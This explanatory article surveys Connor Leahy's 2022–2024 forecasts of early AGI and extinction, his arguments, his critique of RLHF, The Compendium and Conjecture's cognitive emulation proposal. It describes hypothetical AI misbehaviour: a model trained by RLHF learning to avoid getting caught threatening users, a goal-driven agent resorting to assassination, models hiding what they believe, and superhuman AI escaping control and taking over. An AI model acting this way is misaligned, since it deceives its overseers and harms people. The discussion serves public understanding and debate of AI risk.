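# Connor Leahy's forecasts of early AGI and catastrophe, 2022–2024

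## What did Connor Leahy predict between 2022 and 2024?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career building language models and warning about their dangers. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which later released several of the earliest large open-source models. In March 2022 he started Conjecture, a London AI safety company. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* names Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as the other founders. He led Conjecture until 2026, and ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* now lists him as US Executive Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on policy to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. He posts on X as @NPCollapse. TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes* traces his worry to 2019, when he took GPT-2 to a Munich hackathon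 on his laptop and came away convinced that AI was going to kill everyone, although the model could barely write coherent sentences.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability at or above the human level, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. A timeline is someone's estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by date. P(doom) is someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It depends largely on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its makers intend. A person can have a short timeline and a low p(doom), or the reverse. Leahy expected AGI soon and was pessimistic about the outcome, but he gave dated probabilities only for AGI's arrival.

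### Two definitions of AGI

Leahy used "AGI" in two ways, so his forecasts are hard to interpret without knowing which he meant. He explained both to the host Gus Docker on 19 January 2023 in *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He began by calling AGI "ultimately a marketing term" and said he had no claim to the one true definition.

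Leahy's strict definition of AGI answers an objection he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that AGI is a bad concept because no system can do everything. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well but can't write books. Leahy replied that an AGI need not match every specialised tool, but that if it faced the protein-folding problem, it would invent, build and use AlphaFold. He also said, more briefly, that AGI has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack.

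Under the loose definition, AGI is a system that can learn any task to human level or above with a reasonable amount of computing power and effort. Leahy thought GPT-3 already met it. He argued that most office work can be recast as turning one sequence of text into another, and that a large GPT model with enough labelled examples can learn most jobs of that kind. He conceded that there were many it had not learned, so GPT-3 met the definition only if "any task" means something like "most office tasks". He also admitted enjoying the arguments this started. He had moved to the stricter definition because people complained about the loose one, although he suspected that most of them would have called GPT-3 AGI if it had been described to them in advance.

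By April he seldom called ChatGPT and GPT-4 AGI. He told Docker that he still considered them AGI, but nobody liked his definition. He was interested in a system powerful enough to learn, do science and potentially threaten humanity's existence. This is close to the strict definition, but it includes danger in the meaning of AGI, which makes the claim that AGI is dangerous partly true by definition.

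### The forecasts in date order

The forecasts come from four long interviews. The first is a 2022 conversation with Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast The Inside View, and the second is the January 2023 episode. The Future of Life Institute published another episode, *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, on 20 April 2023. The last is Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, which Spencer Greenberg hosted and released on 22 June 2023.

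| Date | Venue | Claim | AGI in which sense | Deadline implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Interview with Michaël Trazzi | AGI within five years is likely enough to plan around, even at 30%; alignment will probably not be solved in time | Not stated | About 2027 |
| 19 Jan 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 30% chance of AGI in the next four or five years | Strict | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
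| 19 Jan 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 50% by 2030 or 2035 | Strict | 2030 or 2035 |
| 19 Jan 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 99% by 2100 | Strict | 2100 |
| 19 Jan 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 1% that it has already happened unnoticed | Strict | Already past |
| 19 Jan 2023 | Future of Life Institute | GPT-3 is already AGI | Loose | Already past |
| 20 Apr 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Human extinction is the default outcome if nothing changes | Strict | None |
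| 20 Apr 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Once AI can do real science, it is too late | Strict | None |
| 20 Apr 2023 | Future of Life Institute | The world ends before more than 10% of cars on the street are autonomous | Not stated | None |
| 20 Apr 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI probably writes correct, interesting papers before it can empty a dishwasher | Not stated | None |
| 20 Apr 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 70–80% that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic gets there first | "Transformative AI" | None |
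| 20 Apr 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Chinese companies will not catch up soon | Not applicable | Vague |
| 22 June 2023 | Clearer Thinking | Each two-year period brings at least as much progress as the one before | Not applicable | First check in mid-2025 |
| 22 June 2023 | Clearer Thinking | "In the next couple of years": death, a slowdown, or partly controllable systems | Powerful AI agents | About 2025 |
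| 22 June 2023 | Clearer Thinking | A powerful unaligned agent kills everyone within perhaps six months, at most a few years | Powerful AI agents | Counted from switch-on |

### From a planning assumption to the "joke timeline"

In the Trazzi interview, Leahy used five years mainly as a planning assumption. He said that other organisations entertained the idea of AGI in five years, while Conjecture was acting on it. He thought even a 30% chance was enough to justify this, because AGI in five years called for work that nobody would bother with if it were fifteen years away. He thought researchers would certainly solve alignment if they had a hundred years, but with only five years and almost nobody working on it, he mostly agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that they would not. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written that people in the field should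 aim to "die with dignity". Leahy said that he expected to die and meant to enjoy the attempt.

Leahy repeated the 30% figure in January 2023 as part of a fuller distribution. He introduced it as "the joke timeline I usually give people", so it is hard to know how much weight to put on the figures. He had just told Docker that predicting intelligence was something of a fool's errand and that he had only a folk theory of it. He also said he was withholding his full model because it included his guesses about what AI still lacked, and he did not want to help anyone build it. The figures are therefore a rounded summary of a view he did not fully disclose. They are still the most precise forecast he offered, and he gave them in answer to a direct question about timelines.

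These numbers almost certainly refer to strict AGI. Earlier in the episode he had said that he was using the higher standard, and just before giving the numbers he put the world "two to five insights away" from "the strong version of AGI". He guessed that each insight would be about as hard as inventing the transformer, the neural-network design behind the GPT models. He thought well-directed researchers could find all of them in a single year, but that it might take longer because markets and science were inefficient. The 1% also supports this reading, because if he had meant loose AGI, which he thought GPT-3 had already reached, he would have put the chance that it had already happened close to 100%. The 1% was for the possibility that aliens with a good theory of intelligence could patch GPT-3 into a full AGI.

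For somebody with a reputation for extreme views, the distribution is rather spread out. It leaves a 70% chance of no AGI by early 2028, and half the probability falls after 2030 or 2035. The slack between those two years matters more than it seems to. Thirty points over the first five years is six points a year. If the 50% mark falls in 2030, the next twenty points arrive in about two years, at ten points a year, and AGI is becoming more likely each year. Put the mark in 2035 and the pace drops to about three points a year. Leahy did not choose between the two readings. (The 25% within five years that comes up later in the episode is Docker's figure, from a question about stock markets.)

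Leahy said he had already seen GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and would happily make predictions about it or GPT-5. He would probably accept a set of bets if someone else drew them up, but he did not care enough about changing minds to arrange any himself. In April he declined to bet on when AI would do real science because he did not expect to be alive to collect.

### April 2023: extinction as the default

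Three months later, Leahy sounded more pessimistic and gave no dates. Docker asked whether interpretability, the effort to work out what goes on inside a neural network, could keep pace with the models. Leahy said no and added, "I expect us to die." He called this "the default outcome of the default world" but said it did not have to happen, because people had made the decisions that led here and could make different ones. He also did not expect cognitive emulation, his company's proposal for a safer kind of AI, to be ready in time. He did not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, ever to solve the problem.

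Leahy meant the condition "if nothing changes" seriously. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in May he signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the condition makes his forecast hard to score, because governments and companies are always changing something and Leahy did not say how much change would count.

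The claim about science came from an exchange in which Docker first asked when an AI would get a paper into a reasonably good journal. Leahy thought that was already possible and said it mostly measured how careless reviewers are. He thought GPT-2 could probably have done it outside the sciences. Docker then asked about a paper that other researchers would cite a lot. Leahy answered that any criterion good enough to identify real science would be met too late to be useful: "by the time it can do that, it's too late". If nobody had aligned such a system by then, he said, little or no time would be left.

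Docker then asked whether AIs would produce credible papers before they could empty a dishwasher. Leahy asked whether he meant credible or correct, and they settled on correct and interesting. Leahy thought the papers would probably come first. He also volunteered what he called a concrete prediction, that the world would end before more than 10% of cars on the street were autonomous. The prediction has a threshold that anyone could check, which is rare in this record, but it has no date. Because it only says which event comes first, slow progress on self-driving cars would leave it unresolved for decades. People could only ever see it fail, since nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true. Leahy did not say which streets he had in mind or how autonomous the cars had to be.

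Taken together, Leahy's April claims imply that AI will do real science first, that very little time will then remain unless somebody has solved alignment, and that household robots and self-driving cars will arrive late or never. He named no year for any of this, but he said that if he had fifty years, he would probably do the kind of slow theoretical research MIRI did, and that he didn't have fifty years.

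In the Future of Life Institute's April episode, Leahy said OpenAI was clearly ahead of its competitors and thought Anthropic might have passed DeepMind. He expected Anthropic to train an equivalent of GPT-4. Meta was far behind, and Apple, as far as he could tell, was doing nothing. Google had money and alarmed leaders, but he thought this did not mean it could catch up, because so much of the skill of training large models was unwritten know-how. He gave a 70% or 80% chance that one of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would create transformative AI, provided that governments stayed out of it, culture did not shift and people did not revolt. He spread the remaining probability over other actors, including ones that did not yet exist. He called Chinese companies "really far behind" and mentioned China's struggle to make advanced chips. He did not expect them to catch up "anytime soon", but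 gave no probability or specific date.

Docker also asked whether AI progress might flatten for lack of data or computing power. Leahy said it would at some point, but he expected that to happen after the apocalypse.

### June 2023: "the next couple of years"

Leahy came closest to giving a short-term deadline on Clearer Thinking, where he said he expected one of three things within a couple of years. AI agents might become so powerful so fast that everyone dies. Events might slow down, or governments might take control. Or a laboratory might build what he called a proto-aligned system, which does what its user tells it, including harmful things, and is safe only as long as people follow the manual. He considered even this precarious, because such a system would kill everyone if it leaked onto the internet. The third outcome could also occur together with the second. His deadline of roughly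 2025 was for at least one of these outcomes, not for extinction specifically, and he gave no probability for any of them.

He was more definite about what would happen once somebody switched on a sufficiently powerful unaligned agent. He thought everyone might be dead within six months, and though unsure of the speed, he predicted it would take no more than a few years. He had in mind descendants of AutoGPT, a program that runs GPT-4 in a loop so that it sets itself sub-goals, searches the web and acts on the results. He considered the 2023 version too weak to be dangerous and the remaining work "just engineering".

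When Greenberg pressed him to make the case that danger was near, Leahy predicted that the next two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two, and that each two-year period after that would bring even more. He called this his crazy prediction. He left open how to measure progress, and in January he had said he thought every available metric was terrible.

In the same conversation, he said that it was "already basically too late" to react to the exponential and that humanity had "not yet obviously lost". Quoted separately, these remarks give different impressions of his forecast. The first was probably a complaint about how slowly people respond, and the second his actual estimate.

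Leahy later repeated the warning in general terms. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, he argued that if people build systems more capable than humans at politics, business and science, and fail to control them, the future will belong to those systems. In 2024 he and his co-authors published The Compendium, a book-length web text on the risks of AGI, and he returned to the Future of Life Institute podcast to discuss it. The discussion covered AI companies' motives, the lack of a science of intelligence, jobs and superintelligence.

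### Did he give a p(doom)?

Leahy did not state a p(doom) of his own in any of the three interviews from 2023, though he may have done so elsewhere. Two figures from these interviews could easily be mistaken for his. The 30% in the April episode is his recollection of the view of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF and whom Leahy thought too optimistic. The "10 or 20" percent on Clearer Thinking is the risk that a hypothetical AI developer believes in but carries on regardless. Leahy said society should take away that developer's car keys. A commenter under the forum copy of the *Conjecture internal survey* recalled that Leahy was at "something like 90% doom". Leahy's own statement, "I expect us to die", supports a weaker claim, that he presumably put the chance above half, at least on the path he saw the world taking.

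Sala (2023), in *Conjecture internal survey*, polled Leahy's employees in April 2023 and received 23 responses. One question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 70% and the mean was 59%. A second question added other causes, such as deliberate misuse, and the median rose to 80% and the mean to 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question. The questions set no time limit. The answers allowed for the possible benefits of safety work, and Sala expected that they would have been higher otherwise.

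Leahy's own answer, if he gave one, cannot be identified. The results also provide little independent support because, as the same commenter noted, a company whose founder expects disaster soon will tend to attract people who expect it too.

The staff's estimates of timing were less unusual. Eighteen of them estimated when AGI would arrive, using the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting website that pools its users' predictions. Their median years ranged from 2027 to 2035, and most were 2030 or 2035. The Metaculus community's estimate was 2031, and Sala warned that this figure had probably anchored the responses. In January, Leahy had given 2030 or 2035 as his own even-odds date, which is in the same range. The definitions differ, so the match is rough, but in early 2023 his middle estimate for AGI was close to the Metaculus community's.

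## Why did he expect AGI soon, and catastrophe after it?

Leahy began his case for early AGI by comparing human and chimpanzee brains. In the Future of Life Institute's January 2023 episode, he told Docker that a human brain is basically a chimp brain with the same structures and kinds of neurons but more parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a neural network's size. He compared the difference to the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He also argued that evolution had strongly favored larger brains, since human childbirth is unusually dangerous because babies' heads are so large.

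The other half of the argument was culture. By Leahy's account, anatomically modern humans spent about 70,000 years making hand axes and little else. Then art and new tools appeared quite suddenly, perhaps in one East African tribe, and spread. Skeletons from before and after look the same, so he attributed the change to "memes", Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that pass from mind to mind and evolve. Ideas evolve much faster than genes because people can try many of them within one generation. An AI could easily have both advantages, because its makers can train it on what humanity has written and its size isn't limited by the birth canal. Leahy therefore expected AI to catch up quickly on what had taken humans thousands of years.

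He called the prehistory wild speculation and said that one weird rock in Africa could overturn it. But the argument has a problem that better archaeology wouldn't fix. If abilities exploded while bodies stayed the same, then people with big brains achieved rather little for tens of thousands of years, and culture made the difference. A large language model has already absorbed a great deal of written human culture, so whatever it still lacked in 2023 had to come from something other than culture.

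Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) had already objected to the idea that AI would be to humans as humans are to chimps. Chimps can hardly understand human politics or science, but humans can use physics, game theory and evolutionary theory to work out general facts about any future intelligence, such as that its resources will be finite and that patterns inside it will compete for them. This is a fair point about understanding, but understanding offers little protection, just as a weak chess player who knows the rules still loses to a grandmaster.

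The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a more modest objection. It attributes human dominance over chimps to a qualitative divide between them and accepts that a similar divide might open between AI and humans, but finds no reason to be, say, 90% confident that it will. The chimp comparison shows that similar brains can end up with very different amounts of power, but not how likely this is to happen again, or when.

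### Missing insights and sudden jumps

Leahy based his dates on a guess that two to five insights were missing. Nobody can check that count because he did not share the list, but it is consistent with his estimate of even odds of AGI by 2030 or 2035, which would require one insight every year and a half at the fast end and one every six years at the slow end. He also said that if AGI did not arrive very soon, the reasons would be "contingent" and not fundamental. That makes his argument hard to test, because he could attribute almost any delay to the inefficiency of markets and science.

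He expected progress to come in jumps. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, roughly its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as the model grows. Leahy thought people misread them because the tasks a model can do are what matter, and a model may fail a task almost completely until it reaches a certain size and then solve it. He described the smooth curve as the sum of thousands or millions of S-shaped curves, one for each ability, and said no theory could predict where any of them would rise.

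Some of these jumps come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will solve it about 60% of the time. The underlying skill has improved fairly gradually, and anyone measuring single steps could have predicted the jump. But they would have to know in advance which steps to measure, and Leahy complained that nobody did.

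### Updating "all the way"

Leahy's remaining reason was that he had so often underestimated AI. He would decide that some ability was years away, and then AI would soon have it. Around 2019 he thought, "screw it, I'm updating all the way."

He was appealing to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Take a hypothesis H, such as AGI by 2030, and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. Then:

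P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability you give an event today must equal the average of the probabilities you might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance but is certain to raise that to 50% after next year's models should say 50% now. Leahy had noticed that he expected to be surprised, always towards shorter timelines, and he was right that this is irrational.

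However, the rule concerns the average revision, so a person can expect to revise upwards most of the time without breaking it. Suppose you are at 60%, with a 90% chance of going up to 65% and a 10% chance of falling to 15%. The average is still 60%, so you have no reason to revise now, even though you will probably see a run of small surprises in one direction. Applying the rule also requires expectations about future evidence, and the rule doesn't determine whether "all the way" means AGI in three years or in fifteen. Leahy's own probabilities were well short of certainty.

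His record of surprises was also less one-sided than the story suggests, since he expected self-driving cars and dishwasher-emptying robots to come late. In the Future of Life Institute's April episode, he gave a simpler rule, that when you don't know the future, you should predict that what just happened will happen again. That is a sensible default for a trend like falling loss, but it gives little support to predictions of something that has never happened, like an AI takeover.

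### Markets and bets

If AGI was so close, investors should arguably have noticed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* on 10 January 2023, nine days before the first episode came out. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect to die soon or become much richer have little reason to save, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it.

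Leahy's numbers show how large the gap was. In the standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, a multiple of expected growth, and the yearly chance that everyone dies. If AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the six percentage points a year he gave to its arrival would alone add about three percentage points to real rates.

Share prices are harder to interpret, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish defended using interest rates instead in an appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. Leahy saw the difficulty too. When Docker asked whether AI companies should be worth more, he replied that maybe investors should short them all, because the companies were going to kill everybody.

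His main reply was that a market is efficient only relative to what a particular person knows. He compared himself to an assistant who sees the chief executive dead before anyone else knows. He also argued that markets handle unlikely, extreme events badly, because traders smooth out small swings by accepting occasional large losses. He said he could make a trillion dollars on options if markets could survive AGI, but he didn't think they would.

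A comment beneath Chow and colleagues' appendix contains a better version of this defence. Traders get paid for correcting the price of one share against another, but nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending so that a client can spend the money sooner. I think this weakens the interest-rate argument considerably, though it gives no positive reason to expect AGI soon. Leahy's own version is flawed because a trader could profit even if the market didn't survive AGI. Someone who foresaw AGI in 2028 could buy the right shares in 2023 and sell them in 2026, once other people had begun to see it coming. Leahy did have inside information, since he had seen GPT-4 before its release, but that was a much better basis for betting on GPT-4 than on AGI.

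He refused in April to bet on when AI would do real science because of the same worry about payouts. Economists had already got around this problem by paying the pessimist up front, so that he could spend the money before the predicted catastrophe. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan later described paying Greg Colburn $250 on the same terms, with $500 due back.

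This removes the payout problem, but such bets are weaker evidence of belief than they seem. Doubling the money over almost thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. A pessimist who can borrow for less should take out an ordinary loan, which also wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world. Leahy could still have used the format to make his April claim testable. An optimist would have paid him in advance, and he would have paid back double if people were still alive two years after an AI did real science.

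### A fragile world

Early AGI would not have to be deadly, but Leahy thought it would be. He explained why a week after the first interview, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023). His first example was medicine bottles, which had no seals for decades, until somebody poisoned Tylenol in American shops, killing several people and inspiring copycats. He also told Docker about a government official who once asked colleagues what would stop a teenager from flying a drone loaded with dynamite through their office window, to which the answer was nothing.

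Leahy concluded that the world copes with small and medium shocks, such as Covid, but not with large ones, such as the Black Death. He argued that people are safe mostly because few want to commit mass murder and those few are rarely clever, and that AI could remove that protection. He asked Docker to imagine a system no smarter than an average person that has read every book, runs at superhuman speed in many copies and does whatever its owner asks. He called such systems sociopathic, though not evil. If someone asked one to maximise their chance of becoming president, it might resort to assassination, because its goal would not rule that out. He said that people in security services had no idea how to defend against a hundred such agents as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann.

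His examples also show that societies learn. Drug makers added seals, and that government now has defences against drones. Leahy worried that societies make these repairs after an attack, and that a big enough attack might leave nobody to make them. But by his own account, humanity survived the Black Death. A fragile world makes a terrible disaster more likely, but showing that such a disaster would lead to extinction takes a further argument.

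The claim that AI would lack scruples is also open to dispute. Language models learn from human writing, in which murdering a rival is plainly wrong, and they often refuse such requests. They don't obviously behave like a program that maximises one number. Another answer is that defenders will have AI too. Supporters of open AI development often argue that spreading the technology widely would stop any one party from dominating. That works only if defence can keep up with attack, which it didn't in the cases of the pills and the drone.

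Leahy regarded human misuse as one of the better outcomes. In the scenario he thought most likely, nobody would intend harm. He told the Future of Life Institute that people would use AI for clerical work and coding, and everything would look fine "until very suddenly". The loss curves would show nothing odd. Then the systems would start taking actions that nobody understood, and their makers would apply more RLHF and continue.

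### What RLHF leaves unknown

Leahy objected that in RLHF, a rating shows whether people liked an answer but not why. In the Future of Life Institute's April episode, he compared the method to clicker training an alien and gave the example of a model that threatens a user and gets a thumbs down. The model might learn not to threaten users, but it might also learn not to get caught threatening them, to use fewer full stops, or to avoid the word "green". He thought it would probably learn a mixture, and nobody can tell which mixture from the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

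Conjecture had found a small example of training with an apparently unintended effect. Its researchers asked two GPT models for random numbers. One spread its answers fairly evenly, while the other, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, put almost all its probability on two numbers. Leahy assumed that nobody at OpenAI had intended this, and asked what else the training had put into the model. He explained that Conjecture had at first thought the model was trained with RLHF but later learned that it wasn't, so the example is evidence about training in general more than about RLHF.

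Leahy was right that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different lessons, but this doesn't show that a model will learn a dangerous one. He conceded that the lesson might generalise as intended: "Maybe it does." His conclusion, "I expect us to die", relied on a security mindset, the computer security term for treating a system as unsafe until someone shows that it is safe. He compared RLHF to protecting a password file by moving it two folders deeper, which might stop a careless snoop but won't stop someone who is searching for the file. His test of whether a method worked was whether anyone on the internet could find a prompt that made the model say something OpenAI didn't want it to say.

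Docker pointed out that ordinary computer security fails all the time and people survive. Leahy replied that those systems weren't powerful enough to kill everyone. I think this difference in power is the crux. His strict standard makes sense for a system that could exploit one small hole to end humanity, but it is far too strict for a chatbot. So the critique of RLHF can't establish the danger without the claim that AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone.

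Paul Christiano's position shows that people can accept this critique without sharing Leahy's conclusion. Leahy said he expected Christiano, who helped create RLHF, to agree that it doesn't solve alignment. But he understood Christiano to be much more hopeful about neural networks and open to methods short of mathematical proof. One was "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to get a model to reveal what it really believes even if it is deceptive. Leahy thought this looked too hard. He warned that his summary of Christiano's views was a straw man, and admitted that whenever he raised his disagreements, Christiano had good counterpoints.

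Leahy also thought there would be only one critical try. Scientists can normally recover from a failed experiment, but he thought an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. In January he illustrated this with the first atomic bomb test, claiming that scientists at Los Alamos had gone ahead despite a 30% chance of igniting the atmosphere. That figure is wrong, as their calculations had convinced them well before the test that ignition was practically impossible. The corrected story still fits his argument, because the physicists had a theory that let them rule out disaster in advance and AI developers had no comparable theory.

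### The Compendium

In 2024 Leahy set out the whole case in *The Compendium*, written with Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. *The Compendium* concludes on its front page that if companies create AIs that outsmart humanity, "it would be game over", because nobody knows how to keep control of them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), Leahy said that the existing arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews and full of needless jargon. He wanted a version for non-technical readers, and gave his co-authors much of the credit for writing it.

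The argument starts with companies racing to build AI smarter than humans. Large technology firms back them, and governments are joining in. Developers grow these systems through training instead of writing them line by line, so they don't understand what they have made. Methods like RLHF teach a system not to show bad behaviour, which Leahy and his co-authors compare to a game of whack-a-mole. They argue that as AI becomes more powerful and independent, its goals will diverge from human ones, even if it has no hostile intentions. They conclude that humans will lose, because powerful entities control weaker ones.

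The conclusion depends on two of these premises, that AI will become far more powerful than humanity and that its goals will diverge from ours. A superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted would raise hard political questions, but it wouldn't kill everyone by default. A badly aligned system that people could switch off would be a nuisance. The date of AGI matters mainly because it determines how long researchers have to solve the problem.

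The claim that the powerful control the weak has exceptions. In stable democracies, generals take orders from civilian politicians despite commanding far more force. One possible reply is that a coup needs many people to cooperate, while copies of one AI might coordinate much more easily. Even so, the principle supports a loss of human control better than it supports extinction, since humans have wiped out many species but have also protected others in nature reserves.

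Whether people could keep AI pursuing the goals they intended depends a lot on how suddenly AI improves. The authors compare humans checking the research of superhuman AI to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. If progress is gradual, the better comparison may be good scientists reviewing slightly better ones, who have to show their working and pass tests in many extreme situations. The case for catastrophe therefore depends more on Leahy's belief in sudden jumps than on the number of missing insights.

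The Compendium also tries to explain why companies would build something so dangerous. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that profit alone couldn't account for the race, and sorted the people behind it into five groups:

- Utopists, including many people at Anthropic and OpenAI, think they must build AGI first so that it turns out well.
- Big technology companies want power, and by 2024 they were supplying most of the money.
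- Accelerationists think new technology is always good.
- Zealots, a small group, would be happy for AI to replace humanity.
- Opportunists follow the money and were in blockchain before.

Leahy publicly debated some of his opponents, including the hacker George Hotz, the AI researcher Joscha Bach, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist who posts as "Beff Jezos".

He accused the companies of copying the tobacco industry by calling for more studies and voluntary commitments to delay regulation. He also argued that anyone worried enough about AGI would already have left these companies, so their leaders' confidence proves very little. That is a good reason to discount the leaders' reassurances, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the risk. The same kind of selection also affects organisations whose staff joined because they were worried.

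By November 2024 Leahy had changed his mind about who might stop the race to AGI. In January 2023 he had been very sceptical about governments slowing AGI down, and had thought it easier to coordinate with a few laboratories. He had also hoped that DARPA, the US military's research agency, might put $10 billion into alignment. Now he said that no private company should be building AGI, and that humanity should decide democratically whether anyone ever does. He said the head of a laboratory who felt trapped in the race should go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper that would listen, and ask for help in stopping everyone at once.

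The Compendium gives ordinary readers more modest advice, covering civic action, communication and coordination. Some early readers found it odd that a document about human extinction ended by asking them to post online and talk to their friends. The authors had drafted a final section on how such steps could add up to preventing extinction, but cut it from the first version because they couldn't get the point across well enough in time.

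## What was cognitive emulation, and what became of it?

On 25 February 2023, five weeks after giving his "joke timeline", Leahy set out a technical proposal with Gabriel Alfour in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). He discussed it with Docker that April in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is an AI system with many parts, only some of them neural networks, that reasons in steps a person can follow. It should stay within limits its makers know in advance and accurately describe what caused each answer. Conjecture said it wanted "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs".

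Leahy proposed cognitive emulation as a compromise because he didn't think he had the fifty years that slow theoretical work would need. He wanted bounded systems that engineers could build sooner and that would be safe enough to help with research on aligning superintelligence. Conjecture planned to use them to speed up that research, ideally before anyone deployed an AGI.

### How a CoEm would work

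If a cognitive emulation (CoEm) played chess well, Conjecture wanted it to do so for the same reasons a person does. It would copy the steps of human thought, and could use neural networks or ordinary code to do so. People would have to be able to understand the CoEm itself, unlike the "ems" that the economist Robin Hanson had written about, which were simulations of particular human brains. People might trust an em because they trusted the scanning process, even though the em itself would be a black box.

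Conjecture used "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how, which covers most of modern machine learning. It accepted that a useful CoEm would contain some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. The post compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe use of memory by default but lets programmers label a section of code "unsafe", so that everyone knows where to check for problems.

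Suppose an insurance clerk wants to know whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The clerk pastes the policy and the customer's letter into one large model, which answers "not covered" and gives a fluent explanation. But the explanation is more text from the same model and may have little to do with how it reached that answer. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that if someone asked him why GPT had said something, he couldn't give a real answer, and he couldn't fix it either.

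A CoEm might split the job up like this:

1. A small language model copies the dates and events out of the letter, along with the sentence each came from.
2. Ordinary code checks that the policy was in force on the day of the damage.
3. A second language model picks out the clauses that might apply.
4. Written rules compare the facts with those clauses, in the order an experienced claims handler would.
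5. If two clauses conflict, the program stops and asks a person.

If the system wrongly rejects the claim because step 1 mistook the date of the letter for the date of the leak, a checker can find the error, correct it and rerun the remaining steps. Steps 1 and 3 still contain Magic, and the record won't show why the model confused the dates. But the program can only process claims, so the damage is limited. The approach is harder to apply to a task like designing an experiment, because nobody can write down all the steps a good scientist takes.

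Conjecture also proposed a test for whether something was a CoEm. Replacing the people in any scheme that relies on them with CoEms should not much change how the scheme behaves. Conjecture reasoned that laws and institutions already cope with beings of roughly human ability. One reader objected that society clearly can't make its corporations behave safely, since they were racing to build AI. Another replied that food and medicine were at least much safer than in Victorian times.

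The proposal is in tension with Leahy's view that the world is fragile and that people are safe mostly because few want to do mass harm. Conjecture expected to leave most human emotions, values and desires out of a CoEm, so that users could use it for any task. A CoEm would therefore lack much of what Leahy thought kept people safe. Conjecture admitted that a malicious or negligent user could still cause disaster. It hoped only to get from "everything blows up always" to a situation where careful people could avoid disaster.

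### Could it work, and in time?

Many commenters on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* complained that it didn't explain how to build such a system. One said it sounded like a wish. Conjecture had said it would share few technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Another commenter asked why anyone would hide a method for controlling AI. The reason may be that a method for getting more out of small models by combining them would also help those companies. But the secrecy meant outsiders couldn't judge whether Conjecture had a workable plan.

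Conjecture conceded that its approach was a slower path to AGI. It compared the CoEm to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. One commenter pointed out that AI researchers had tried something similar before deep learning and it hadn't worked. A more hopeful reader mentioned the race to sequence the human genome, in which a rival project started nearly seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. However, the rival had a faster method, which Conjecture did not claim to have.

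A slower system could still succeed if customers preferred it or governments banned the alternative. Readers asked which of these Conjecture was counting on, and the answer wasn't in the post. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post sympathetic to the idea, judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic weren't interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded.

One commenter guessed that a CoEm would take 10 to 15 years to build, and that mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The first figure may be too high, because it was for AI modelled on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had said it wasn't attempting. But the commenter was right that a slow project needs somebody to delay mainstream AI, and the post had no plan for that. Leahy signed the open letter calling for a pause the following month, and in April he said he didn't expect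 CoEm to be ready.

### Is human-like reasoning safe?

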